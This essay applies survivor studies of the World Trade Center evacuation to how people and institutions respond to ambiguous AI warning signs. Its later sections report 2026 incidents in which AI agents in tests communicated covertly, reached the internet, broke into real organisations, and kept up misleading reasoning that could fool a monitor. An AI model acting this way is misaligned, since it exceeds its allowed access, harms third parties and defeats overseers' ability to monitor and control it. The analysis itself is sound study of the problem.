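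About a third of the survivors from the upper floors took a lift for at least part of the way down. An express lift covered the 78 floors to the lobby in about a minute, which could save someone who had waited too long to walk. But people had to change lifts on the 78th floor, where a crowd was waiting when the plane struck that floor, and survivors reported numerous deaths. Some of those who died there may have left their desks quickly.

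Late starts do not explain all 619 deaths, because the dead also included people who had gone down and come back, and managers and wardens who had stayed on purpose. Even if everyone had left at once, some might not have got below the crash in time. NIST calculated that the express lifts could carry about 1,340 people from the top section of a full tower before the second crash. That leaves about 1,200 of the 2,500 for the stairs. At about 90 people a minute, the rate at which people came out of the North Tower's stairwells, they would need 13 minutes, and those at the very top would take longer than that to get below the crash unless the stairs were clear. Leaving at once would probably have saved most of the 619, but with little time to spare.

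Averill and colleagues estimate that leaving early and using the lifts saved roughly 3,000 lives in the South Tower. They assumed that nobody had started to leave before the second crash, that no lifts had worked, and that the tower had then emptied at the North Tower's rate. On those assumptions, over 3,000 people would have been inside when it fell, more than 2,000 of them trapped above the 78th floor. But this seems to be the number who would have died, and 630 people died anyway, so the number saved would be about 2,400. That figure compares what people did with staying put for sixteen minutes, so it does not measure how many people died because of the typical five-minute wait.

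### The people missing from the averages

In the survey, the upper floors of the South Tower appear to have evacuated faster than any other part of either building. Survivors from floors 77 to 110 reported an average delay of 4.2 minutes, compared with 7.1 minutes on floors 43 to 76. They also got out of the building sooner, in 25.5 minutes on average compared with 34.9, even though they started higher up.

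Lift use accounts for part of the difference in total evacuation time, but the average delay underestimates the true delay because it leaves out the people who waited and died.

Averill and colleagues warn of this bias but do not estimate its size. For a rough estimate, suppose that the three-quarters who got down waited 4.2 minutes on average and that everyone in the remaining quarter was still on their own floor when the plane hit, 16.5 minutes after the first crash. The average for the whole group would then be at least 7.3 minutes (0.75 × 4.2 + 0.25 × 16.5), almost the same as the 7.1 minutes on the floors below. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since some of the dead had left their floors and were waiting for a lift, but the bias is large enough to account for the entire difference between the two groups.

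The same bias affects anything else the survey measured on those floors. If most of the people who talked things over for ten minutes died, such discussions will seem shorter among the survivors than they were. The bias also exaggerates how often people used lifts, because people who left late and took the stairs were less likely to survive.

### Why most people could afford to wait

About 7,500 people came down the North Tower's three stairwells in roughly 100 minutes, an average of 1.3 people a second. Without the last 27 minutes, when dust and debris from the South Tower's collapse had slowed everyone, the rate was 1.5 a second, or one person every two seconds from each stairwell. A common rule of thumb is that an ordinary door at the foot of a stairwell can let out one person a second, so each stairwell was emptying at about half that rate.

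Within about five minutes of the first crash, people were leaving the North Tower at a rate that stayed roughly constant until the South Tower fell. Three-quarters of those below the 77th floor had left their offices in the first five minutes, so this steady flow suggests that they were queuing. In the survey, 73 per cent of North Tower survivors said the stairs were too crowded. Galea and colleagues found that 85 per cent of their North Tower interviewees had stopped at least once on the way down, most often because of congestion.

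When people are queuing, the time it takes to empty a building depends mainly on how many people there are and how fast the stairs can carry them. At 1.5 people a second, 7,500 people need about 83 minutes. If one person leaves five minutes late, somebody else takes their place on the stairs, and the last person still gets out at about the same time. The evacuation takes longer only if the stairs are empty while people are still upstairs, or if somebody starts down after the queue has cleared.

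Delay matters more when the exit is about to close, because unused capacity on the stairs cannot be recovered. Stairs that carry 90 people a minute lose capacity for 450 people if they stand empty for five minutes. This hardly mattered in the lower North Tower, because the tower stood long enough for the queue to clear. In the upper South Tower, the exit closed after sixteen and a half minutes, while people were still on their floors.

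Simulations that NIST ran with two computer programs show the same thing for a building with undamaged stairs. The buildingEXODUS program moves each simulated person from one half-metre square to the next, while EXIT89 moves people between larger areas and slows them as the crowd gets denser. In half the runs everyone started leaving immediately, and in the other half each person waited a random time of up to ten minutes. The table gives the minutes needed to empty one tower. The ranges for EXIT89 run from an emergency pace to a normal one.

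| People in the tower | Program | No delay | Delays of 0 to 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,800 | buildingEXODUS | 52 | 55 |
| 8,800 | EXIT89 | 58–78 | 71–74 |
| 19,800 | buildingEXODUS | 110 | 112 |
| 19,800 | EXIT89 | 97–117 | 92–113 |
| 25,500 | buildingEXODUS | 141 | 142 |
| 25,500 | EXIT89 | 114–140 | 119–139 |

Averill and colleagues give simulated evacuation times of 52 to 71 minutes for 8,800 people. The 19-minute difference combines the effects of delay and the choice of program, because the shorter time comes from buildingEXODUS without delay and the longer from EXIT89 with delay. Within buildingEXODUS, delay added at most three minutes. Within EXIT89, it added 13 minutes for 8,800 people moving at the emergency pace but shortened the evacuation by four minutes at the normal pace. For 19,800 people, it shortened the evacuation by four or five minutes at either pace, because people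 who left at different times got in each other's way less. The choice of program and walking speed usually affected evacuation time more than delay did.

Nobody had validated either program for emergencies in 110-storey buildings, and both assumed the stairs were free of smoke, water and injured people. So the comparison between runs is more reliable than the totals.

Delay matters much more in a phased evacuation than in a full one. In a simulation of 600 people moving from three floors to a point three floors below a fire, the evacuation took about four minutes if everyone left at once and about eleven if they waited up to ten minutes. Because 600 people do not fill the stairs, nearly all the extra waiting was added to the total time.

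### A few very late starters

In the NIST runs nobody waited longer than ten minutes, although some people in the towers did. Galea, Sharp and colleagues (2007), in *Investigating the Impact of Occupant Response Time on Computer Simulations*, tested more realistic delays by simulating the North Tower in buildingEXODUS with 8,239 people. They varied only when people started to leave, and averaged 50 runs for each set of delays.

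| Delays assumed | 90% out (minutes) | 98% out (minutes) | Everybody out (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 50 | 53 |
| Up to 2 minutes | 45 | 52 | 56 |
| Taken from survivors' accounts | 46 | 72 | 85 |

Realistic delays added only three minutes to the time by which 90 per cent of people were out, but 32 minutes to the time by which everyone was out. The people who waited longest to leave determined the total evacuation time, because they came down long after the crowd had gone and the empty stairs helped them only by letting them walk faster.

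The longest delays in the simulation are based on very few people. The researchers took their realistic delays from 58 published accounts and 78 interviews. Two people in the published accounts (3.4 per cent) took more than an hour to leave, and two in the interviews (2.6 per cent) took more than 26 minutes. A few others in the published accounts took between 17 and 63 minutes. The simulation spread these delays at random over the building, but the real ones may have occurred mostly among people trapped by debris.

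Even with the long delays, the simulated tower was empty 17 minutes before the real one fell. Galea and colleagues later concluded that everyone who was able to escape from the North Tower probably did. That may be a slight overstatement, since the simulation left out people with impaired mobility, and the group on the 64th floor had an hour in which it could have left. But the conclusion is consistent with the small number of deaths below the crash.

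### If the towers had been full

On 11 September each tower held fewer than half the people it could have held on a busy day. Averill and colleagues estimate that about 14,000 people might have died if each tower had held its full working population of 19,800, not counting visitors.

To make the estimate, the researchers first adjusted the buildingEXODUS simulation until it roughly reproduced the real evacuation. They gave most people delays of between 6 and 30 minutes, much longer than survivors reported, to account for time spent resting, changing stairs and making way for others. They also put imaginary doors in the stairwells that closed for two minutes at a time. They then added the extra people and stopped each run at the time the real tower fell.

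When the North Tower collapsed, 6,200 people were still inside, 3,800 of them trapped above the crash and 2,400 on their way down from below it. In the South Tower there were 8,377, of whom 3,900 were trapped above the 77th floor and 4,477 were lower down. The total is nearly 14,600, so the published figure of 14,000 is rounded down.

Galea and colleagues reached a similar result for the North Tower. With about 25,500 people inside, their simulation left 4,384 dead or trapped above the crash and 3,108 on the stairs, or 29 per cent of occupants, compared with 31 per cent in NIST's run. The agreement gives only limited support to either result, because both teams used buildingEXODUS, which Galea's group had written.

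A few minutes of waiting would have led to many more deaths in a full tower. People would still have been queuing on the stairs when it collapsed, so each minute the stairs stood empty at the start would have left about 90 more people inside at the end. In the real North Tower, those minutes only made the queue finish a little later. Low attendance that morning was one reason people could wait and still get out, though they could not have known that attendance would matter.

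The position of the stairs affected survival more than any plausible change in delay would have. Galea and colleagues simulated the North Tower evacuation with one stairwell left intact through the crash zone. Assuming that people knew about the stairwell, another 1,049 escaped, and the evacuation took only about two minutes longer. Corbett, writing for the History channel's website, points out that the stairwells were about 70 feet apart in the North Tower and about 200 feet apart in the South, where one stairwell stayed passable. He also argues that each tower should have had a fourth stairwell, because one had a restaurant at the top and the other an observation deck. Nobody knows whether a fourth stairwell would have survived the crash.

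### The costs of leaving early

Leaving at once carried some risk, because debris and people were falling onto the plaza. One of the first firefighters to die was reportedly hit by a falling person, and debris injured many evacuees. A survivor from a floor in the 100s of the South Tower took a lift down, walked out at 9:03, and was hit in the arm by a piece of metal when the second plane struck.

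About ten minutes after the first crash, police and building staff started sending people out through the underground concourse. Averill and colleagues think this prevented many deaths and injuries. Someone who waited ten minutes therefore had a safer route out than someone who left immediately. But about 41 per cent of the South Tower's survivors, more than 3,000 people, got out before the second crash. Debris and burning fuel are known to have killed 18 people outside, none of them tower occupants. For people on the upper floors of the South Tower, the plaza was clearly less dangerous than staying inside.

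Crowding, one of the reasons for phased evacuation, was a more serious objection to emptying both towers at once, but it applied mainly to full buildings. Fewer than 9,000 people were in each tower that morning, and more than a thousand left the South Tower by lift, so the stairs had enough capacity.

People coming down also met firefighters going up. In the North Tower, 63 per cent of survivors said firefighters or police on the stairs had held them up. Averill and colleagues found that these encounters had no significant effect on how long people took to descend, all else being equal, and suggest that people who had stepped aside caught up with the queue. When Galea and colleagues added 300 firefighters to one stairwell in their simulation, it emptied only two and a half minutes later than it did without them.

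The crowd probably slowed the firefighters more than the firefighters slowed the crowd. Firefighters carrying equipment reported taking about two minutes a floor to climb 30 or more floors. In British trials, firefighters with breathing apparatus and hoses climbed 28 floors at half a minute a floor, with nobody coming down. Tiredness probably explains some of the difference, because many firefighters in the tower had further to climb. A faster climb probably would not have saved many people above the crash, since the North Tower's upper floors had no stairs left and the fires covered several floors. An earlier evacuation would have cleared the stairs sooner, so the crowding is a reason to stagger departures, not to stay in the building.

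Some of the delay also saved lives. On a floor in the 80s of the North Tower, a survivor and a colleague put out the flames on a secretary, one with bare hands and the other with a sweater. If they had left at once, she would probably have died. In the South Tower, at least two people who were safely below the 78th floor when the plane hit climbed back up to reach the injured, and both died. Several survivors credited one of them with saving their lives.

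## What the evacuation findings predict about ambiguous warning signs from AI

An AI warning sign, like a thud heard from a desk away from the windows, could mean something terrible or nothing much. Writers on AI safety have argued for years about how people will respond to such signs. The best-known argument starts from the smoke-filled room experiment, in which students mostly ignored the smoke when other people were in the room.

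### Yudkowsky's argument

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. But when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it (this is called common knowledge), so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

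Yudkowsky thinks that people who see smoke under a door and hesitate are worried about what others will think, though they believe they are unsure whether there is a fire. If they were unsure about the fire, an alarm should leave them even less sure, since it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it doesn't.

Yudkowsky was arguing against the view that it was too early to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental task as well as a person. Anyone who plans to wait until AGI is close needs a sign that it is, and he expected no sign that people would agree on. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. People further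 from the work would have known even less.

An impressive result is also ambiguous, since it could mean either that AI has become more capable or that the task was easier than anyone thought. Yudkowsky says that when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without much general ability. He took AlphaGo's later victory at Go more seriously, but people could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy too.

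He also doubted that the experts who said AGI was far away were basing the claim on a forecast. At a conference where a panel had largely agreed on this, he asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a high score on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. The best programs then scored 50 to 60 per cent on it, and within months one had reached about 70.

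Yudkowsky predicted that shortly before AGI arrived, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about how dangerous AI is, so he was right that milestones like these would not settle the argument. But worrying about AI has become much less embarrassing since 2017. The heads of leading AI companies now do it in public, although nothing like a universal alarm has sounded.

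### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, accepts that people are less cautious when others are watching. She disputes that they are waiting for an alarm, or that an alarm would get them to act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a smoke alarm was ringing. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a vest told them to leave.

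Grace's most serious example is the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, which killed ten people in the restaurant. She quotes Edwin Galea, of the HEED study, who said that customers who had paid for their meals thought they had time to finish them, although they could see the smoke and hear the alarms. Some of her other evidence is much weaker. It includes a rerun of the smoke experiment that the researcher never wrote up, and tweets from people ignoring alarms, who are not a random sample.

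Grace thinks people who obey alarms often do so because a school or employer insists, or because the alarm gives them a reason to leave other than their own fear. Alarms also wake people up. None of these effects requires common knowledge that leaving has become acceptable.

Grace thinks people usually escape danger by talking. Someone asks casually whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs and agrees, and a third gets up to look. Each remark makes it easier to express a little more concern, or a little less. She was once with colleagues in a foreign city when they heard a very loud bang. They joked about it and changed the subject, while she kept worrying and quietly looked it up on her phone, behaviour that Turner and Killian would have called milling.

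She also questions whether people are mainly afraid of looking frightened, since she would find it similarly hard to wear a cape in public or correct a professor's equation in front of a class. Walking out of a room can seem like asking everyone else to follow, and it is painful if nobody does. This fits the woman on the 28th floor of the North Tower, who thought she ought to do something but didn't want to leave without her group.

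Grace argues that concern about chemicals that damage the ozone layer and about early genetic engineering grew in much this way, from a few worried people and without one decisive event. On the forum LessWrong, where her essay also appeared as *Beyond fire alarms*, a reader replied that Yudkowsky would probably agree that natural fire alarms are rare. The reader considered this bad news, because without an alarm nothing creates common knowledge of the danger.

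The evidence from the towers mostly supports Grace about fires. Very few survivors left because of an alarm, yet three-quarters of those on the lower and middle floors of the North Tower had gone within five minutes. This isn't a clean test, though, because the crash itself partly served as an alarm. Everybody in an office felt the floor lurch at the same moment and could see that the others had felt it too. In the South Tower, people had different evidence depending on where they sat, and they heard instructions over the loudspeakers to go back. Even so, about three-quarters of the people who had been above the 78th floor had got below it by the time the second plane hit.

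That is a good result for a group with no proper alarm, but most of the others died. Grace doesn't claim that the ordinary process is fast enough for AI either, and she says in a footnote that she suspects the coordinated response will come too late.

### Warning shots

Recent writers tend to ask whether a "warning shot" would be enough, meaning an event short of catastrophe that frightens people into acting. Many used the phrase in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that officials had often dismissed predictions of such incidents, and that some security experts thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make them act.

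Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had already argued that a warning shot might achieve little. In August 2025, *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, described the response to AI systems that had lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests as "a collective shrug". People always had an excuse, such as that the test was contrived or that the AI was only playing a role. An AI that is too weak to do much harm also looks harmless when it misbehaves, and one that is "a tenth of the way to superintelligence" would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

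They also think a shock mostly helps people who already have a plan. The United States responded to the attacks of 11 September by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. They suggest that after a disaster involving a fairly weak AI, companies might say the remedy was to build a smarter one.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, published in 2026 on LessWrong, sets out eight conditions for a warning shot to work. The event has to be likely, early enough, vivid, sudden and surprising. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and a workable policy has to be ready. A pandemic made with AI's help would be vivid, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and governments might want more AI to develop treatments. The post also argues that disruption to daily life counts for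 more than technical damage. Hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine for a few hours made little lasting impression abroad, whereas the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline led to queues for petrol in the United States and involved the White House. The post concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response.

A mathematical model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. In a simplified version of its argument, suppose that a disaster would cost every company *D* and would happen with probability *p* whoever built AGI first. Winning the race is worth *W* − *pD* and losing it is worth *S* − *pD*, so the advantage of winning is *W* − *S*, however large *D* is. A warning shot that makes disaster look worse therefore gives no company a reason to slow down unilaterally. It can even speed up the race when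 a company thinks the risk is *p*₁ if it wins and a higher *p*₂ if its rival does, because the advantage of winning is then *W* − *S* + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*D*, which grows with *D*.

This result depends on every company believing that somebody will build AGI anyway. If a warning shot made them all willing to stop, they would be choosing between a race and no race, and *D* would matter a great deal. The model also allows for a warning shot bad enough to bring in new liability laws, which would change the payoffs.

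*Warning shots*, another 2026 post, is more hopeful. It argues that politicians could wait for a disaster in other fields because their own lives were not at stake, whereas AI threatens them as well. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before they had seen one explode. A commenter replied that most people's beliefs about such risks are emotional and change when something visceral happens. Evidence from the South Tower gives both views some support. Many people there who could see that others were in danger did not feel in danger themselves, so a politician who reads about an AI incident may well see it as somebody else's emergency.

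### Five predictions

The five predictions below are all inferences from the survivor studies, which had nothing to do with AI. They assume that people treat a disputed technology somewhat as they treat an unexplained bang.

An ambiguous AI warning sign will probably lead to a lot of talk before it leads to action. Seven in ten North Tower survivors talked to others before leaving, and only one in ten HEED interviewees headed for the exit as their first action. With AI, the talk would be commentary, questions to the company, hearings and open letters, and any binding rules or halts would come later. This prediction is hard to get wrong, because institutions nearly always talk first. A more demanding prediction is that, of two equally serious incidents, the more ambiguous one will have the longer gap between its disclosure and the first binding step. The evidence from the towers for this is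 mixed. People in the South Tower had less to go on than people in the North Tower, but NIST did not find that they looked for information more often.

Reassurance from an AI company or regulator should stop some people who have already begun to act on a warning sign. A legislator might drop a half-written bill, for example, or a customer might resume a suspended contract. In the South Tower, some survivors turned back after the announcement. Others kept going, some because they had seen the danger themselves or distrusted the Port Authority. Reassurance about AI should therefore have most effect on people who know about an incident only from the company or regulator offering it. The prediction would be wrong if people who heard the reassurance carried on with their plans as often as similar people who had not. The effect might be weaker than in the towers, because AI companies have an obvious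 interest in playing down bad news and many listeners know this.

A few people who act early should persuade many others to follow. In the towers, a boss running through the 35th floor shouting for everyone to get out did more to get people moving than a long discussion had. In Kinateder and Warren's experiment, people were also more likely to leave if the person next to them did. For AI, this suggests that warnings and resignations will spread from people whose judgement others already trust, such as senior researchers. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of Anthropic set out a plan for slowing AI development, days after two of the company's former safety researchers had voiced their concerns in public. That order of events fits the prediction, but all three may have been reacting to the same news.

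To separate these explanations, researchers could compare teams that had the same information, some with a colleague who spoke out and some without. If the other members spoke out equally often in both kinds of team, early movers would have made no difference. Early movers could also discourage others from speaking out. Grace points out that concerns often come to signal a political side, after which one group is embarrassed to express them and the other is embarrassed not to. People in the towers did not face this pressure because the evacuation had no opposing sides.

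Past alarms will probably make some people take a new warning more seriously and others less. The evidence for this is weaker, since it comes mostly from individual survivors who had drawn opposite lessons from the 1993 bombing. People already disagree in this way about AI. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that industrial disasters usually follow several near misses, which teach staff that the danger was exaggerated because nothing terrible happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* makes the opposite case in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, whom it takes to be reassured by how little harm the incident did. It compares the incident to a cancer patient's first cough, whose mildness is no evidence about how bad the disease will get.

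A survey could test this by asking the same people how worried they are about AI before and after an incident. The prediction is that some will become more worried and others less, so the average would understate how much individuals changed. It would be wrong if nearly everyone moved in the same direction.

The last inference is that most people and organisations that respond to a sign will do so fairly soon, while a few will take much longer, as happened in the North Tower. AI companies and governments might show the same pattern in how long they take to adopt a new safeguard after an incident. Response times that bunched around a single late date, such as the day a law came into force, would be evidence against this.

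A study of how long companies take to adopt AI safeguards would understate the delay if it left out companies that never adopted any, just as the survivor studies understate evacuation delay by leaving out the dead. For AI, the group left out may be larger than the group studied, because a company can ignore an incident for years without suffering for it.

### Leaving alone and stopping together

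All five predictions assume that a person who decides to act can do so. Office workers in the towers could, because they knew where the stairs were or could follow somebody who did. Anyone who walked down was safer, even if the rest of the floor stayed.

Unlike leaving a building, stopping work on a dangerous kind of AI may require several rivals to act together. Astral Codex Ten estimates that if one leading company stopped, progress would slow by less than 10 per cent, because its staff and computing power would go elsewhere. After the Hugging Face incident, Soares told the Associated Press that stopping the development of smarter models would probably "require global collaboration" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*).

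Slow responders matter much more when companies must all agree to stop, because none can stop until the slowest is ready. In the North Tower, the typical person was unaffected by whoever left last. Suppose five companies must agree, and each independently has a 75 per cent chance of being ready by a certain date. The chance that all five are ready by then is only 24 per cent (0.75 to the fifth power). If the companies influence one another, the chance could be higher or lower.

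Common knowledge also matters more for AI than it did in the towers. It made sense for people in the South Tower to leave even if they didn't know whether everyone else would. But a company that is willing to stop only if its rivals do needs to know that they are willing too, and they need to know the same about it. So Yudkowsky's account of alarms may be more accurate about AI than about fires. Common knowledge need not come from an alarming event, though. Astral Codex Ten quotes Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the newsletter Transformer, who saw a July 2026 open letter by AI company staff mainly as a way of creating it.

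The comparison holds better for smaller actions that one person can take alone, such as a researcher leaving a company or reporting a problem, or a customer ceasing to use a product. For these, the evacuation findings are a reasonable guide to how colleagues affect one another, although resigning is a much greater sacrifice than walking downstairs.

### Signs that arrive as reports

People in the North Tower felt the building move, whereas most people learn of an AI warning sign by reading about it, and the main source is often the company responsible. Platformer notes that nobody required OpenAI to publish as much detail about the Hugging Face incident as it did.

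The people in Kuligowski's interviews usually felt in danger only after seeing some sign of it for themselves. Written reports about AI will therefore probably move people less than the North Tower's shaking floors did, and the South Tower is the better comparison. Still, a report can be enough for some people. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, someone who works for an AI safety organisation says they found the arguments about extinction intellectually convincing for years, but didn't feel them until they learned the details of the Hugging Face incident. The writer had been relying on a sense that "as nothing like this has ever happened, it never will", which is very close to normalcy bias. But the writer already followed the subject closely, and so was more like a fire warden than a visitor to the towers.

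### How much time the waiting uses up

A five-minute delay hardly mattered on the 50th floor of the North Tower, but it could use up most of the time that someone on the 95th floor of the South Tower had to spare. For AI, nobody knows how much time there is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) says that experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. A government that takes two years to pass a law would have time to spare if the danger were twenty years away, but would be too late if it were one year away. The minutes of delay in the towers therefore can't be converted into months or years for AI.

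The longer time scale also gives people more than one chance to respond. There may be many AI incidents before any catastrophe, and people can discuss each one for months. But they can also get used to the incidents, as people in the towers got used to sirens. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* gives the example of armed robots and drones, which have spread in small steps without any one step causing a worldwide outcry.

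### When checking is the right response

For people on most floors of the North Tower, leaving unnecessarily would have meant losing half an hour of work and making a long climb back. A needless halt to AI research could do far more harm, including delaying medical treatments and letting a less careful rival get ahead. The case for checking first is stronger when false alarms do more harm.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the loss from stopping for a false alarm, and *L* the extra loss from waiting for a check if the danger is real. If the check gives the right answer, checking before acting is better when (1 − *p*) × *C* is greater than *p* × *L*. With a one in ten chance of danger, checking first is better as long as *L* is less than nine times *C*. On the upper floors of the South Tower, *L* was far more than nine times *C*, because waiting could be fatal and leaving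 unnecessarily would have done little harm. For AI, both *C* and *L* could be enormous, and people who disagree about whether to act on a sign often disagree mainly about *L*.

The rule also requires a check that can find something out. Some doubts about AI incidents can be investigated. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, objects that the written reasoning OpenAI quoted from its models may not show why they acted as they did, since research has found that models sometimes invent plausible reasons. Investigators with access to the models can examine that question, much as the man on the 78th floor could ring the police. But about two-fifths of the survivors who looked for information in the towers never found what they wanted, and checking after the useful sources have run out only adds delay.

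One way to limit this is to decide in advance what result would be enough to act on. Grace recommends choosing measurable thresholds for AI alarms before anyone has a reason to argue about them, and getting people with authority to agree on what should follow. Several AI developers have made voluntary "if-then commitments" of this kind, which specify the precautions they will take if a model has a particular capability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* describes these commitments as a partial way around the problem of prediction, since they don't depend on knowing when the capability will arrive.

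The Port Authority's plan for phased evacuation was also decided in advance, and the deputy fire safety director in the North Tower at first followed it because he didn't know the event was beyond what it covered. Commitments about AI could fail in the same way if a dangerous model did something that nobody had thought to measure. Someone would need the authority to order a halt when the signs didn't match the plan, and a way to hear from the people who could see those signs.

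## How companies, staff and officials reacted to AI incidents in 2026

In late May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that some AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using ordinary software) were leaving one another messages on an improvised board and reaching the internet during tests that allowed neither. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same board. They decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and the security team rebuilt it and restarted the tests. Within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 22 days after the June alert.

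The staff on call in June knew about the message board and carried on, perhaps because odd behaviour in a hacking test seemed normal. The leaders who dealt with the July outage, by contrast, did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The deputy fire safety director in the South Tower likewise missed the police order to evacuate.

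### What people knew, and when

The table shows what the public learned on each date. It draws on the companies' announcements and, for Meta and Google, on Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) and Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

| Date | What became public | Harmless explanation on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face; nobody said whose | – |
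| 21 July | The agent was OpenAI's | The models were fixated on a narrow test, with some safeguards off |
| 30 July | Claude models had broken into three organisations | A faulty set-up had connected them to the internet, and their instructions described a simulation |
| 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a British government test | None from a faulty set-up, since the testers had allowed internet access |
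| 5 August | A Meta model had broken into another company | An error by the testing company |
| 26 August | OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs | The models were trying to complete their tests |
| 9 September | Anthropic had found a fourth break-in | Anthropic withdrew its earlier one |
| 18 September | Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May | The testing company's error, and the model stopped when it found the companies were real |

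Most of these explanations concerned one supplier, Irregular, a security firm that ran tests for all four companies. Irregular had given a fictional target the same name as a real organisation's website, and some of its test machines had unintended internet access. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the events were therefore a problem of managing a supplier rather than four companies losing control of their models. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, also attributes the Google case to human error.

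That explains how those models got online, but not everything they did there. It doesn't explain the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's models had no open connection and found their own way out. It doesn't explain the British test either, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.

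Anthropic's view changed most. Its July announcement, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the events as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). The models had been told that they were offline, and their written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Six weeks later Anthropic published the results of experiments on the same incidents. Researchers had re-run the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards the harmless interpretation, and that investigators should not have made such strong claims based on what the model had written. The same reasoning would also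 have misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors.

Google's vice president of security engineering said that "the model acted appropriately" because it had stopped after finding that the companies were real. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured when a research model stopped for the same reason. But when researchers re-ran that case from earlier points, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the original stop may have been luck. Three incidents are too few to establish whether Gemini is more reliable.

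### Who checked with whom

Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that by 24 July rival executives were pressing OpenAI to publish more about the break-in. OpenAI (2026) had meanwhile brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and by 29 July it was also working with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk.

Anthropic began looking through its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three break-ins among about 141,000 test runs. On 27 July it told Irregular and began contacting the organisations affected. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

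Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until this review. Irregular then told all the relevant companies in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). So OpenAI's disclosure probably led Google to learn of its own incidents within about ten days, through a competitor and a shared supplier.

The companies differed in how much they disclosed. Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August in a statement that Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described as very brief and vague. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta was still investigating and promised a full account later. Google informed the three affected companies but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported the story in September. Google had decided that public disclosure was unnecessary, according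 to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts to send to METR, an outside investigator, and found a fourth break-in, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Inviting METR had therefore helped before its investigation began. That investigation was to run for an initial eight weeks, with full access to the transcripts and permission to question staff.

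In the week of 24 August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry it had begun that summer (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

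### Who moved first

Calls to slow down had begun before any of these incidents became public. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to explicitly call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said at the time that it was worried AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight.

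The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatures, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. The total later reached 1,224. With so many names on the first day, the organisers had probably been collecting them for some time, quite possibly since before the Hugging Face break-in.

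The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to The Decoder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with the White House. He also said the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

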